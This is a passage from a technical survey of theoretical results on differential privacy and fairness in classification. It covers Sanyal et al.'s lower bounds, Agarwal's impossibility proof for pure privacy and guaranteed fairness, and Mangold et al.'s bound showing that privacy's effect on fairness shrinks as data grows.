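Theorem 1 applies to any algorithm with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that makes no mistakes on subpopulations with two or more training examples. For any target α below 2.5%, there is a population on which such an algorithm has an overall error of at most α and an accuracy discrepancy of at least 50 percentage points. The proof requires that no label has a probability above 10%, so there must be at least ten labels.

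A model can have low overall error and still fail on rare subpopulations. Suppose these subpopulations together make up 2% of the population, and there are ten times as many of them as training examples. Nearly all of them are then missing from the training data. A model that guesses among ten equally likely labels for this minority group is wrong about 90% of the time on it, but this adds only 1.8 percentage points to the overall error.

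No private algorithm satisfies the theorem's assumption exactly. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 1.1, group privacy forces an error of at least about 50% on a subpopulation with two examples. This hardly affects the conclusion, since very few rare subpopulations appear twice. More importantly, a non-private algorithm would also fail on the subpopulations missing from the sample, so the theorem does not show that privacy causes the discrepancy.

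#### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 replaces the assumption of no mistakes with a weaker one. It sets a threshold s₀, the smaller of ln 2/ε and ln(1/(2δ)), rounded down. The algorithm must have an error of at most p₁ on every subpopulation with more than s₀ examples. The theorem also assumes that:

- the label of one subpopulation reveals nothing about the label of another;
- rare subpopulations make up less than half of the population;
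- the data contain, on average, at most one example of each rare subpopulation.

The threshold comes from group privacy. If a subpopulation has s ≤ ln 2/ε examples, e^(sε) is at most 2, so the error for two equally likely labels is at least 1/(1 + 2), or a third. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound of (1 − F)/3, where F is the prior probability of the most likely label. For two equally likely labels, that bound is a sixth.

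At ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/100,000, s₀ is 6. Once ε exceeds 0.69, s₀ is zero, and the minimum applies only to subpopulations missing from the data.

The theorem then states that

accuracy discrepancy ≥ (1 − F)(1 − p)γ₀/3

where γ₀ approaches 1 as ε falls or as rare subpopulations become more numerous relative to the data. The overall error is at most about p + p₁, so it can be low at the same time. Unlike the theorem that pure differential privacy rules out guaranteed fairness, this one allows δ > 0 and gives a size for the gap.

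The full version in the appendix also subtracts (1 − p)p₁ from the bound. With two equally likely labels and ε = 0.1, group privacy forces an error of at least 33% on a subpopulation with seven examples, so p₁ must be at least 0.33. The bound is then negative and guarantees nothing. But it is enough to assume that the algorithm is accurate on common subpopulations, which have thousands of examples each, and then p₁ can be close to zero.

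Even with this repair, the bound does not separate private from non-private learning. If the data contain on average at most one example of each rare subpopulation, at least 37% (e^(−1)) of these subpopulations have no examples in the data. A non-private algorithm can only guess their labels, so its discrepancy is at least 0.37(1 − F)(1 − p), which exceeds the theorem's bound.

The loss of accuracy from privacy is much clearer when rare subpopulations do appear in the data. Suppose each has five examples on average and two equally likely labels. A non-private algorithm then has an error of 0.3% on the minority group, because a few subpopulations are missing from the data. By the group privacy formula, a private algorithm has an error of at least 3% at ε = 1 and 38% at ε = 0.1.

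### Two phases as privacy becomes stricter

When ε is extremely small, the model learns nothing and is equally inaccurate for every group. As ε rises, the model learns the common subpopulations first, which opens a gap between groups. The gap closes as ε rises further and the model learns the rare subpopulations too. The table shows both phases in the label-flipping vote, for a common subpopulation of 10,000 examples and a rare one of five.

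| ε | Error on the common subpopulation | Error on the rare subpopulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48% | 50% | 2 points |
| 0.01 | 31% | 50% | 19 points |
| 0.1 | practically 0% | 45% | 45 points |
| 1 | practically 0% | 12% | 12 points |
| 8 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0 |

Whether stronger privacy widens or narrows the gap therefore depends on the starting point. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 widens the gap, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 closes the gap by making the model inaccurate for everyone. The gap in the smile-detection study closed at ε = 1.15, probably for the same reason.

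Sanyal and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers extremely strong privacy, where ε is proportional to 1/m and δ must be so small that the guarantee is effectively pure. Under these conditions, overall error must be high and the accuracy discrepancy cannot exceed a ceiling. For the population with 100,000 examples and eight common subpopulations, ε would be about 0.00008. With two equally likely labels, however, the theorem's ceiling only falls from 80 points to 67 as ε shrinks. The group privacy formula gives a much tighter ceiling. At ε = 0.00008, error on each common subpopulation must be at least 31%, while the average error on the rare ones is about 50%. The discrepancy is therefore at most about 15 points.

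### Tests on faces, objects and law students

Sanyal and colleagues looked for the two phases in three real datasets.

- **CelebA:** They trained a large network on 160,000 photographs of celebrities to classify gender. They used 11 other attributes, such as eyeglasses or wavy hair, to divide the photographs into up to 2,048 subpopulations. The minority group consisted of all subpopulations with fewer than 40 test images. The discrepancy grew steadily as ε fell. The first phase did not appear, because the model stayed accurate at every ε they tried.
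- **CIFAR-10:** This collection has 50,000 training images of ten kinds of object. It has no attributes to define subpopulations, so the researchers used scores by Zhang and Feldman that measure how much a training image affects predictions. The minority group consisted of test images that depended heavily on an unusual training image. Both phases appeared. Once overall accuracy passed about 75%, stricter privacy meant a larger discrepancy.
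- **Law School:** The data cover about 21,000 people, and two yes-or-no attributes define the minority group. The researchers used private random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, instead of a neural network. Both phases appeared again, with the change at about 80% accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 test is partly circular. Accuracy on an image depends heavily on one training example when the model has to memorise that example, and differential privacy limits memorisation, so it was to be expected that these images would lose the most accuracy. The CelebA and Law School tests do not have this problem, because their groups are defined by attributes, without reference to any model.

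The two phases describe accuracy, and other fairness measures may not follow them. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) reports that on the Compas re-arrest data, the difference in positive prediction rates between groups was 0.24 at low ε and 0.07 at ε = 10, while on a set of AIDS records it rose and fell irregularly. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) found that the same difference between race groups on Compas barely changed at any ε. On US income data, the difference was smallest at ε of 5 and 10.

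### Small subpopulations that were not harmed

Sanyal and colleagues then divided the CelebA photographs again, with 11 different attributes. The subpopulations were very similar in size to those in the first division. Private training had greatly increased the accuracy discrepancy for small subpopulations in the first division, but it did not in the second. As with the reptiles in the species test, rarity alone did not determine which subpopulations lost accuracy.

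The group privacy formula does not apply when a model can learn about rare cases from common ones, as it probably did with bank customers of different ages. It probably can here too, because most faces share the features that indicate gender. The first set of attributes included lipstick, heavy makeup and earrings, and the second included blond hair, pale skin and a double chin. One possible explanation is that some rare combinations in the first set, such as men wearing lipstick, contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so the model has to learn them separately. The researchers did not test this, and the second set also included a necklace and a necktie, which are also linked to gender.

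### Which values of ε the limit reaches

When two labels are equally likely, the minimum error on a subpopulation with s examples exceeds 5% only if sε is below about 3. At ε = 0.1, subpopulations with up to 29 examples meet this condition. At ε = 1, only those with one or two examples do, and at ε = 3 or more, none do.

Researchers often work above that range. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark for private synthetic data, tests values from 0.05 to 20, and includes 10 and 20 partly to allow comparison with earlier work. The encouraging result on chest X-rays used ε = 8, where the minimum error after a single example is 0.03%. Google trained the language model VaultGemma at ε = 2, where the minimum error under the add-or-remove convention is 7% after one example and about 0.1% after three.

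Rare cases still lose accuracy at these values. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained networks at ε = 8 on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They ranked test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Accuracy was nearly the same for the most and least unusual images without privacy, but much lower for the most unusual ones with DP-SGD. They also proved upper bounds on the error of a small network, in which noise raises the bound faster for unusual examples than for the data as a whole. The experiment is stronger evidence, because a higher upper bound does not prove a higher error.

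The losses can be even larger with other algorithms. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) tested private random forests at ε = 1, 10 and 50. Accuracy barely dropped for some subpopulations but fell below 5% for others. The subpopulations classed as privileged in the study lost the most accuracy.

The group privacy limit cannot explain losses like these, or the CelebA result. CelebA has eight times as many training images as test images, so a subpopulation with 20 test images probably had about 160 training images. Even at ε = 0.1, the minimum error under the limit for 160 examples is about one in nine million. At the values of ε that developers commonly use, most of the harm must therefore come from the particular training algorithm, for example from the clipping and noise in DP-SGD, and better algorithms could reduce it.

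At ε = 0.1 or below, the limit is a real obstacle, and collecting more data helps only if it includes more examples of the same rare subpopulations. In Sanyal and colleagues' model, more data does not add examples of the same rare subpopulations, because the number of subpopulations grows as fast as the data. Their result is therefore compatible with the theorem that private and non-private models become equally fair as data grows.

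## The proof that pure differential privacy rules out guaranteed fairness

The minimum error on rare subpopulations shrinks as ε rises, but a second impossibility result applies at every finite ε. Under pure differential privacy, an algorithm that is guaranteed to produce a fair classifier can only produce a constant one, which gives everybody the same answer.

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, were the first to argue for a version of this result. They gave the algorithm a large advantage by assuming that it has access to the exact make-up of the population, not just a sample. Even so, they argued, differential privacy in some cases rules out exactly equal false positive rates and false negative rates across groups. Equal false negative rates are equivalent to equal opportunity, since people who merit a positive decision either receive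 it or do not.

In a master's thesis, *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal (2020) found a gap in the 2019 paper's proof and proved a stronger theorem. According to Agarwal, the 2019 paper claimed that no algorithm satisfying both pure differential privacy and exact equal opportunity can be more accurate than a constant classifier. A constant classifier's accuracy, known as trivial accuracy, can be quite high. On the Adult income data, for example, always answering "no" is right about 75% of the time. Agarwal's theorem also covers approximate fairness, demographic parity and equalized odds.

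### Agarwal's proof

According to the theorem, if an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy for some finite ε and always outputs an approximately fair classifier, whatever the population, then it can output only constant classifiers.

The proof treats the whole population as the dataset. Two populations are neighbours if changing at most a small share σ of one produces the other. With σ = 1/10,000, this matches two datasets of 10,000 people that differ in one record.

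The first step uses the fact that, under pure differential privacy, an output that is possible on one dataset is possible on every dataset. Here the outputs are classifiers and the datasets are populations, at most 1/σ neighbouring steps apart. Over 10,000 steps at ε = 0.1, the probability of a given classifier may shrink by a factor of e^1000, a number with 435 digits, but it stays above zero. Because the algorithm must always be fair, every classifier it could ever output must therefore be fair on every population.

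The second step shows that no non-constant classifier meets this requirement. A non-constant classifier gives at least two people different answers. If both belong to the same group, anyone in the other group must receive a different answer from one of them. So there is always a person in group A and a person in group B who receive different answers. Agarwal builds an unfair population out of copies of these two people.

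Suppose a lender's classifier approves everyone who earns at least $40,000. It refuses a group A applicant who earns $30,000 and approves a group B applicant who earns $50,000.

| Group | Income | Outcome | Share of population | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | Would repay | 49% | Refuse |
| A | $30,000 | Would default | 1% | Refuse |
| B | $50,000 | Would repay | 1% | Approve |
| B | $50,000 | Would default | 49% | Approve |

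The lender refuses all of group A, where 98% would repay, and approves all of group B, where 98% would default. The approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all 0% in group A and 100% in group B. If the classifier instead favours the person from group A, the same construction works with the groups swapped.

These gaps are the largest possible, so loosening the fairness requirement doesn't help. An algorithm that only guarantees a difference in true positive rates below 90 percentage points must still output constant classifiers.

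The thesis used only the first and last rows of this table, with half of the population in each. Nobody in group B would then repay, so group B has no true positive rate, and equal opportunity is undefined. Agarwal added the two small rows to fix this in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a separate paper on the theorem.

The table doesn't violate accuracy parity, because the lender is right about 2% of the applicants in each group, although Agarwal writes that the result holds for "any reasonable notion of fairness". The same lender does violate accuracy parity on a population in which everybody would default, because it is then right about all of group A and wrong about all of group B. But constant classifiers also violate accuracy parity whenever the two groups differ in the share of people who would repay. The conclusion is therefore stronger for accuracy parity,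 since no classifier with fixed answers satisfies it on every population and a purely private algorithm can't guarantee it at all.

The proof also assumes that a classifier always gives the same person the same answer. A lender could instead approve people with some probability, which weakens the result slightly. On populations like the one in the table, the approval probabilities of any two people in different groups may differ by at most the permitted gap. All the approval probabilities then lie within that gap of one common value, so replacing them all with that value would change accuracy by at most the gap. A randomised classifier with a permitted gap of 5 points can therefore beat trivial accuracy by at most 5 points.

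### The error in the 2019 proof

Cummings and colleagues started from a population D and a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on it. They moved in a single step to a neighbouring population D′ on which, they claimed, the same classifier violates equal opportunity. Pure differential privacy would then force the algorithm to output this classifier on D′ with positive probability.

Agarwal found that the classifier still satisfies equal opportunity on D′. The 2019 proof gave the two groups' true positive rates as 1/4 − τ and 1/4 + τ, where τ is a small shift, but both rates are 1.

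Agarwal attributes the mistake to a misuse of conditional probability, and an example shows how it probably arose. With τ = 0.05, suppose that repayers in group A make up 20% of the population, repayers in group B make up 30%, and the lender approves all of them. Those percentages are shares of the whole population, but the true positive rate is the fraction of a group's repayers who are approved, which is 0.20/0.20 = 1 for group A and 0.30/0.30 = 1 for group B. Changing the groups' sizes does not change the rate at which the lender approves their repayers.

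Agarwal thought the same approach could not be repaired, but a different change to the population seems to work for exact equal opportunity. A non-constant classifier refuses somebody. If we add a tiny share of people just like that person, all of whom would repay, the true positive rate in their group drops below 1 while the other group's stays at 1. This one step breaks exact equality, but only slightly. To break approximate fairness as well, we need the long sequence of steps in Agarwal's proof.

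### The theorem does not depend on how strong the privacy is

The conclusion is the same at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 1,000. For example, an algorithm could normally publish the best non-private classifier, but with probability 10^(−100) pick one at random from a list of a million. This algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy with ε of about 244, which gives practically no protection. The theorem still applies to it, because it has a nonzero chance of picking an unfair classifier.

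The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that stronger privacy causes more unfairness, and it can't predict how unfair a particular private model will be. Sanyal and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of both papers, along with the reliance on pure differential privacy and on fairness in every run. Their own lower bound on the accuracy discrepancy does vary with ε.

### Fairness with certainty

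Even without privacy, an algorithm that learns from a sample and must be fair with certainty to every population can output only constant classifiers. Suppose a lender trains an ordinary non-private model on 10,000 records, and the model must be fair to the population the records came from. That population could consist almost entirely of the four types in the table, with only 0.01% resembling the people in the sample. The chance of drawing this sample from such a population is tiny but positive, and the resulting model would be grossly unfair to that population.

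Agarwal correctly notes that the theorem also holds for finite training sets, but privacy plays no part in that result if we judge fairness on the population behind the sample. Privacy matters when the algorithm can see exactly the data on which we will judge it, either because it knows the whole population or because we measure fairness on the training records. A non-private algorithm can then check every candidate and discard the unfair ones. A purely private algorithm can make an unfair candidate extremely unlikely, but it can't rule that candidate out if it might output it on other data.

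The 2019 paper also proves a positive result by relaxing this condition. Cummings and colleagues showed that a private learner can produce a classifier that is approximately fair with high probability, and they gave an efficient algorithm that also stays accurate. Their learner is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with enough data it comes close to the best available accuracy in all but a small fraction of runs.

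The exponential mechanism, a standard tool for choosing privately from a list of options, shows how little we lose by giving up certainty. It gives every candidate a score and picks one at random, with probability proportional to

e^(ε · score / (2Δ))

where Δ is the largest change that one person's record can cause in any score. For a lender, the score could be accuracy minus a penalty for unequal treatment.

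Suppose there are 10,000 records, ε = 0.1, and one record can change a score by at most 1/10,000. If one classifier scores 0.05 lower than another, its weight relative to the other's is e^(−0.1 × 0.05 × 10,000 / 2) = e^(−25), or about one in 72 billion.

The list may contain many bad classifiers, and their probabilities add up. *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners* gives the general bound: with m records and a list of |H| candidates, the mechanism picks one whose error exceeds the lowest by more than g with probability at most |H| · e^(−εgm/2). For a million candidates, the bound in this example is about one in 72,000, so a lender who trained a new model every day would expect to wait about two centuries for a bad one. With about 11,000 records, the bound would fall to one in a million. Yet the mechanism gives every candidate a positive probability, so it fails the standard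 of Agarwal's theorem, as does an algorithm that discriminates every day.

The bound in *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners* (2014) relies on each record having very little effect on the score. One record barely changes the overall error rate, but it can change the true positive rate of a group with 50 repayers by 2 points. Even if the lender could assume that the group always has at least 50 repayers, a classifier that is 5 points worse would have e^(−0.125), or 88%, of the better one's weight, so the mechanism would be almost as likely to choose it. For small groups, the practical obstacle is their size, which is not a factor in Agarwal's theorem.

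*Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) enforces demographic parity under differential privacy and proves that any excess over the target gap shrinks roughly in proportion to log(N)/√N as the number of records N grows. The bound requires no assumptions about the population. By the argument about samples, it also can't hold in every possible run for a useful classifier, so it must hold on average or with high probability.

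### Fairness on every population

The population in the table is unrealistic, and a lender who knows something about the real population may not need a guarantee that covers the one in the table. Suppose the lender knows that incomes have the same distribution in both groups. Then every rule that depends only on income satisfies demographic parity. The lender can use the exponential mechanism to choose an income threshold, at any ε, and the resulting rule will satisfy demographic parity with certainty. It can also be much more accurate than a constant classifier.

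This is consistent with the first step of Agarwal's proof. Any threshold that is possible on one population is still possible on all of them, but now every threshold is fair on every population the guarantee has to cover. Agarwal suggests restricting the theorem to well-behaved populations as a next step, and says the result does not rule out reasonably fair private algorithms for specific applications.

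*Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) uses the example of selecting among applicants and identifies conditions under which the exponential mechanism achieves perfect equal opportunity and is more accurate than choosing at random.

A later impossibility result clearly shows the role of extreme datasets. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (Fish, Gonczarowski and colleagues, 2026) studies where to put a public facility, such as a clinic, along a line. It measures unfairness as the largest extra distance anyone must travel because of privacy, compared with the best non-private location.

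Suppose a clinic is to be built on a 10 km road, with 51 people living at the west end and 50 at the east end. The west end minimises total travel. If one person moves from west to east, the best location becomes the east end. The two datasets are neighbours, so a private algorithm must treat them almost alike. Any location it chooses is at least 5 km from the best one for at least one of the two datasets. By the same reasoning as for a single patient with rare symptoms, the algorithm makes an error of at least 5 km on one of the datasets with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε). That is 27% at ε = 1 and 48% at ε = 0.1.

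Unlike Agarwal's theorem, this one gives a probability large enough to matter, and the probability rises as privacy gets stronger. But it too depends on extreme datasets. Fish and colleagues then kept pure differential privacy for all datasets and asked for fairness only on more natural ones, such as those where people cluster around the middle. On one such family, the largest extra distance is at most proportional to

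(m / (nε)) · ln(1/β)

where m is the length of the road, n the number of people and β the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 people on the 10 km road, ε = 0.1 and β = 5%, this comes to about 30 metres, up to a constant factor. No private algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor, and the same algorithm also achieves the best possible total distance. On this family, fairness therefore adds no cost beyond the cost of privacy.

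### Why δ must be zero

The first step of Agarwal's proof fails under approximate differential privacy, because an output can be possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour. Agarwal points out that earlier algorithms combining approximate privacy with equalized odds are therefore consistent with the theorem.

Even a tiny δ allows a technique called propose-test-release. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) describes it as checking whether the data have a required property before releasing a more accurate answer. A lender could choose a model with the exponential mechanism, then count how many training records would have to change before the gap in true positive rates on those records exceeded 5 points. The lender would add noise to this count, release the model only if the result was above 86, and otherwise refuse every applicant.

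A model that already breaks the 5-point limit has a count of zero, so it never passes if the noise can never exceed 86. Noise with a hard limit violates pure differential privacy, but it can satisfy the approximate version. For example, Laplace noise cut off just below 86 in either direction satisfies it with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/100,000. With this noise, a model with a count of 172 or more always passes. The lender is therefore certain to get approximate fairness on the training records, and gets a useful model whenever the data leave a wide enough margin.

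The same method can't achieve exact equal opportunity. If a model satisfies it exactly, changing one record is typically enough to cause a violation, so the count would be too low to pass.

### When equal opportunity alone removes all useful accuracy

The conflict can arise without privacy. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that exact equal opportunity forces trivial accuracy on some populations. Their result holds even for a model built with perfect knowledge of the population and allowed to approve people at random.

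They give an example with two groups and two types of applicant in each. Scaled up to 800 loan applicants, it looks like this.

| Group | Type | Applicants | Would repay | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 300 | 135 (45%) | Refuse |
| A | 2 | 100 | 75 (75%) | Approve |
| B | 1 | 200 | 150 (75%) | Approve |
| B | 2 | 200 | 160 (80%) | Approve |

The most accurate model makes 550 correct decisions out of 800, or 69%. It approves 36% of the repayers in group A but all of those in group B. Approving everybody satisfies equal opportunity but makes 520 correct decisions, or 65%.

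No other fair model is more accurate. Refusing the 300 applicants of type 1 in group A adds 30 correct decisions, but it lowers that group's true positive rate by 64 percentage points. To lower group B's rate by as much, the lender would have to refuse about 199 people in group B who would repay, which reduces the number of correct decisions by about 137. Refusing only some of the 300 also leads to a net loss, though a smaller one.

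If the rule is relaxed to let the true positive rates differ by up to 5 percentage points, the lender can refuse 23 of the 300 applicants, which adds only about two correct decisions.

The conflict arises only when a person's features do not determine the outcome. If they do, a perfect classifier exists and satisfies equal opportunity. Pinzón and colleagues also prove that equal opportunity and useful accuracy are compatible whenever each group contains some people with a more than even chance of meriting a positive decision and some with a less than even chance. The example fails this condition because everybody in group B is likely to repay. *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024), a journal version, characterises when the two are compatible.

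When the algorithm knows the whole population and has no privacy requirement, exact equal opportunity rules out useful accuracy on some populations but allows a perfect classifier on others. If the algorithm must also satisfy pure differential privacy and guarantee exact equal opportunity for every population, it can output only constant classifiers, even where a perfect and fair classifier exists.

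### Other recent limits

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, also proves limits that do not involve privacy, but measures fairness by the ratio of two groups' average losses, such as their error rates. If even the best possible rule has an error rate of 30% in one group, any rule with equal error rates must have an overall error of at least 30%. Suppose that group makes up 10% of the population and the best rule errs 5% of the time on everybody else, for an overall error of 7.5%. Equal error rates would then require raising the error for the other 90% to at least 30%, at least quadrupling the overall error.

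A second theorem by Than covers learning from finite data when a perfect rule exists. For any learner, there is a population on which the expected ratio is at least about 1/4. This bound doesn't support Than's conclusion that clean data can't guarantee fairness, because a ratio of 1 means equal treatment and a lower bound of 1/4 doesn't exclude it. The theorem shows the weaker result that the learner can make many mistakes outside the chosen group.

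Watson writes that a unified theory of the limits on privacy, accuracy and fairness is still incomplete, and proposes a minimum number of records, proportional to

d / (ε² · p · F²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, p the minority's share and F the largest permitted gap. Watson presents this as the sample size below which the three goals are infeasible together, but the derivation doesn't establish that. It combines an accuracy requirement, which needs a number of records proportional to d/ε, with a fairness requirement, which needs a number proportional to 1/(ε²pF²). The formula multiplies the second by d, although neither requirement calls for it. The accuracy requirement also comes from a guaranteed minimum, which can't show that better accuracy is impossible. The fairness requirement is still useful as a rule of thumb: halving the minority's share doubles the number of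 records needed, and halving ε quadruples it.

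## How the effect on fairness shrinks as data grows

Agarwal's theorem concerns a guarantee that must hold on every population, but someone who trains a model on one real dataset wants to know how much privacy changes that model's fairness. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper limit on this change for simple models such as logistic regression. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of records, so with enough data, a private model is almost exactly as fair or unfair as the same model trained without privacy.

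The proof uses two facts. Models with similar parameters treat groups similarly, and privacy noise changes the parameters only slightly when the dataset is large.

### Similar parameters, similar fairness

A classifier gives each possible label a score and predicts the label with the highest one. The confidence margin for a person is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label:

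ρ(h, x, y) = h(x, y) − max h(x, y′), over all labels y′ other than y

Here h is the model, x the person's features and y the correct label. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 1.3 for "will repay" and 0.9 for "will default". The margin is 0.4 if the applicant repays and −0.4 if the applicant defaults.

If two models' parameters are a distance r apart, a person's margin differs between them by at most L·r, where L depends on the person. For a linear model, L is twice the length of x. A prediction can therefore change between right and wrong only if the margin is within L·r of zero.

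Suppose the parameters move by 0.05 and L is 2 for everyone, so that predictions can change only for people with margins between −0.1 and 0.1. If 5 of 100 repayers in group A and 20 of 100 in group B have such margins, the true positive rate can change by at most 5 points in group A and 20 in group B. These limits don't depend on the groups' shares of the population. People near the decision boundary are the most exposed to changes, as in the noise formula by Tran and colleagues.

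Mangold and colleagues turn this into a formula with Markov's inequality, which limits how many people can be far above an average. If the average income is $40,000, for example, at most a tenth of people can earn $400,000 or more. Applied to L/|ρ|, the inequality gives

change in accuracy within a group ≤ r · (average of L/|ρ| within the group)

The group can be any set of people, so for the repayers in group A the formula limits the change in the true positive rate. Accuracy parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and, when there are two labels, demographic parity all compare accuracies of this kind, so the formula also limits how much each of these measures can change.

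In large populations, if margins are spread smoothly through zero, the average of L/|ρ| is infinite and the formula gives no bound. The bound before Markov's inequality is applied still works, because the share of people close enough to the boundary to be affected shrinks roughly in proportion to r. For their numerical results, Mangold and colleagues used a tighter inequality that doesn't have this problem.

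### How far privacy moves the model

The non-private model is chosen to minimize average loss on the n training records. The private model is the same model with Gaussian noise added to its parameters, a method called output perturbation.

The noise depends on how far one person's record can move the non-private model. Mangold and colleagues assume that no record's gradient is longer than Λ, so replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most 2Λ/n. They also assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Replacing one record therefore moves the non-private model by at most 2Λ/(μn).

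That distance is the sensitivity, so twice as many records need half as much noise. Every parameter receives its own noise, and the length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, p. (In the previous sections, p was a group's share of the population.) The distance between the two models is therefore proportional to √p/(nε). More exactly, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

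distance ≤ Λ · √(32 · p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ)) / (μnε)

With Λ = μ = 1, 38 parameters, 182,339 records, ε = 1 and δ = 1/n², the distance is at most 0.0022 in 99% of runs. If every input has length 1, only people with margins within 0.0044 of zero could get a different result in those runs.

For DP-SGD, Mangold and colleagues prove the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, if the loss is also smooth. Their bound on the distance grows with 1/√ζ, where ζ is the probability that the bound fails. For 99% certainty, this gives a factor of 10, compared with 2.3 for output perturbation.

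### The combined bound

Theorem 4.4 puts the two parts together. For output perturbation, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

|F(private) − F(non-private)| ≤ χ · Λ · √(32 · p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ)) / (μnε)

- F is a group's fairness level. For equal opportunity, it is the group's true positive rate minus the rate for everyone.
- χ measures how close people are to the decision boundary. For equal opportunity, it is the average of L/|ρ| among the group's members who merit a positive decision, plus the same average among all such people.
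- Λ is the longest possible gradient of one record, and μ the smallest curvature of the loss.
- p is the number of parameters, and n the number of training records.
- ε and δ are the privacy parameters, and ζ is the probability that the bound fails.

The published formula has an additional factor L, which χ already includes.

We can calculate χ from either the private model or the original. A company could therefore give an auditor only the private model, and the auditor could still bound how unfair the original is. However, χ is calculated from people's records, so publishing it without noise could reveal something about them.

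Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound for logistic regression on CelebA, which lists attributes of celebrity photographs, and folktables, which comes from US census data. The groups are men and women, and each figure is an average over the two. The last row is the first result scaled to ε = 0.1.

| Largest possible change, with 99% probability | CelebA | folktables |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 182,339 | 1,498,050 |
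| Equal opportunity, ε = 1 | 10.4 points | 0.17 points |
| Accuracy parity, ε = 1 | 9.8 points | 0.26 points |
| Overall accuracy, ε = 1 | 4.9 points | 0.13 points |
| Equal opportunity, ε = 0.1 | 104 points | 1.7 points |

Since the bound is proportional to 1/ε, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 makes it ten times as large. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 100 points, so the CelebA bound at ε = 0.1 rules out nothing. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 1.8 million records. Mangold and colleagues likewise found the bound meaningful only for ε of at least 1 on CelebA and 0.1 on folktables. At ε = 1, both datasets needed about 100,000 records for the bound to be meaningful, so the Adult income data, with about 45,000, would probably be too small.

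The measured changes in fairness were smaller than the bound. Mangold and colleagues trained 100 private models at each setting, and their fairness approached that of the non-private model at about the predicted rate. When they calculated the bound using the actual distance between the private and non-private models and the actual direction of the change, it was within a small factor of the measured change in fairness. That calculation requires both models, and the non-private one is normally secret.

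A group's size does matter when we use a sample to judge fairness in the whole population, because sampling adds an error proportional to one over the square root of the group's number of records. For a group of 1,000, this error is about 3 percentage points, up to a constant factor. Four times as much data halves the sampling error but cuts the upper bound on privacy's effect to a quarter, so in a very large dataset, most of the uncertainty about a small group comes from sampling.

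### Where the bound stops

The theorem does not guarantee that either model is fair. Mangold and colleagues suggest adding a fairness penalty to the loss so that the non-private model is fair, but choosing the strength of the penalty privately remains an open problem.

The curvature condition is also restrictive. Developers can meet it for logistic regression by adding a penalty on large parameters. A stronger penalty raises μ and brings the two models closer, but it also pulls all scores towards zero, which shrinks margins, increases χ and largely cancels the gain.

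Neural networks do not meet the condition. The margin argument still applies to them, but nobody has a useful bound on the distance between a deep network trained privately and one trained without privacy. Parameter distance may be the wrong measure, because swapping two hidden units changes a network's parameters without changing any prediction. Recent theories of two-layer networks by Xu and Chen and by Zhang and colleagues bound each group's loss or error instead. Most experiments that found unequal harm used DP-SGD on neural networks, so Theorem 4.4 does not cover them.

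### Why more data does not help rare subpopulations

Theorem 4.4 is compatible with the lower bound by Sanyal and colleagues because the two results make different assumptions. Mangold and colleagues keep the population and the size of the model fixed, so every group gains examples as the data grows, while Sanyal and colleagues let the number of rare subpopulations grow as fast as the data.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose logistic regression has one parameter for each subpopulation, and its sign decides the label. A subpopulation has s examples, all with the same label. Only those s of the n records push its parameter away from zero, while the penalty pulls it back, so it settles at about s/(2μn). With Λ = 1, the privacy noise on the parameter has a standard deviation of 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(μnε). Dividing one by the other gives

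parameter / noise = sε / (4√(2 ln(1.25/δ)))

The total number of records cancels out, and only sε matters, as it does in the minimum error from group privacy. The table gives the probability that noise reverses the label at ε = 1 and δ = 1/10,000,000. The subpopulation stays at 0.05% of the data in the middle columns and at five examples in the last two.

| Total records | Examples, fixed share | Wrong label | Examples, fixed number | Wrong label |
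|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 41% | 5 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 1.4% | 5 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | practically 0 | 5 | 41% |

The non-private model gets the label right in every row. Theorem 4.4 still holds for any fixed number of examples n, but its bound does not shrink as n grows. The margins shrink in proportion to 1/n, so χ grows in proportion to n and cancels the n in the bound's denominator.

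Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, reached a similar conclusion for methods that minimise the loss of the worst-served group. Their algorithm's loss for that group exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most about

g√p/(nε) + √(g/n)

where g is the number of groups and n the number of records from all groups together. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is the ordinary cost of learning from a sample. With 10 groups, 100 parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 0.1, both terms are 0.01. With 1,000 groups, the privacy term rises to 1 and the sampling term to 0.1.

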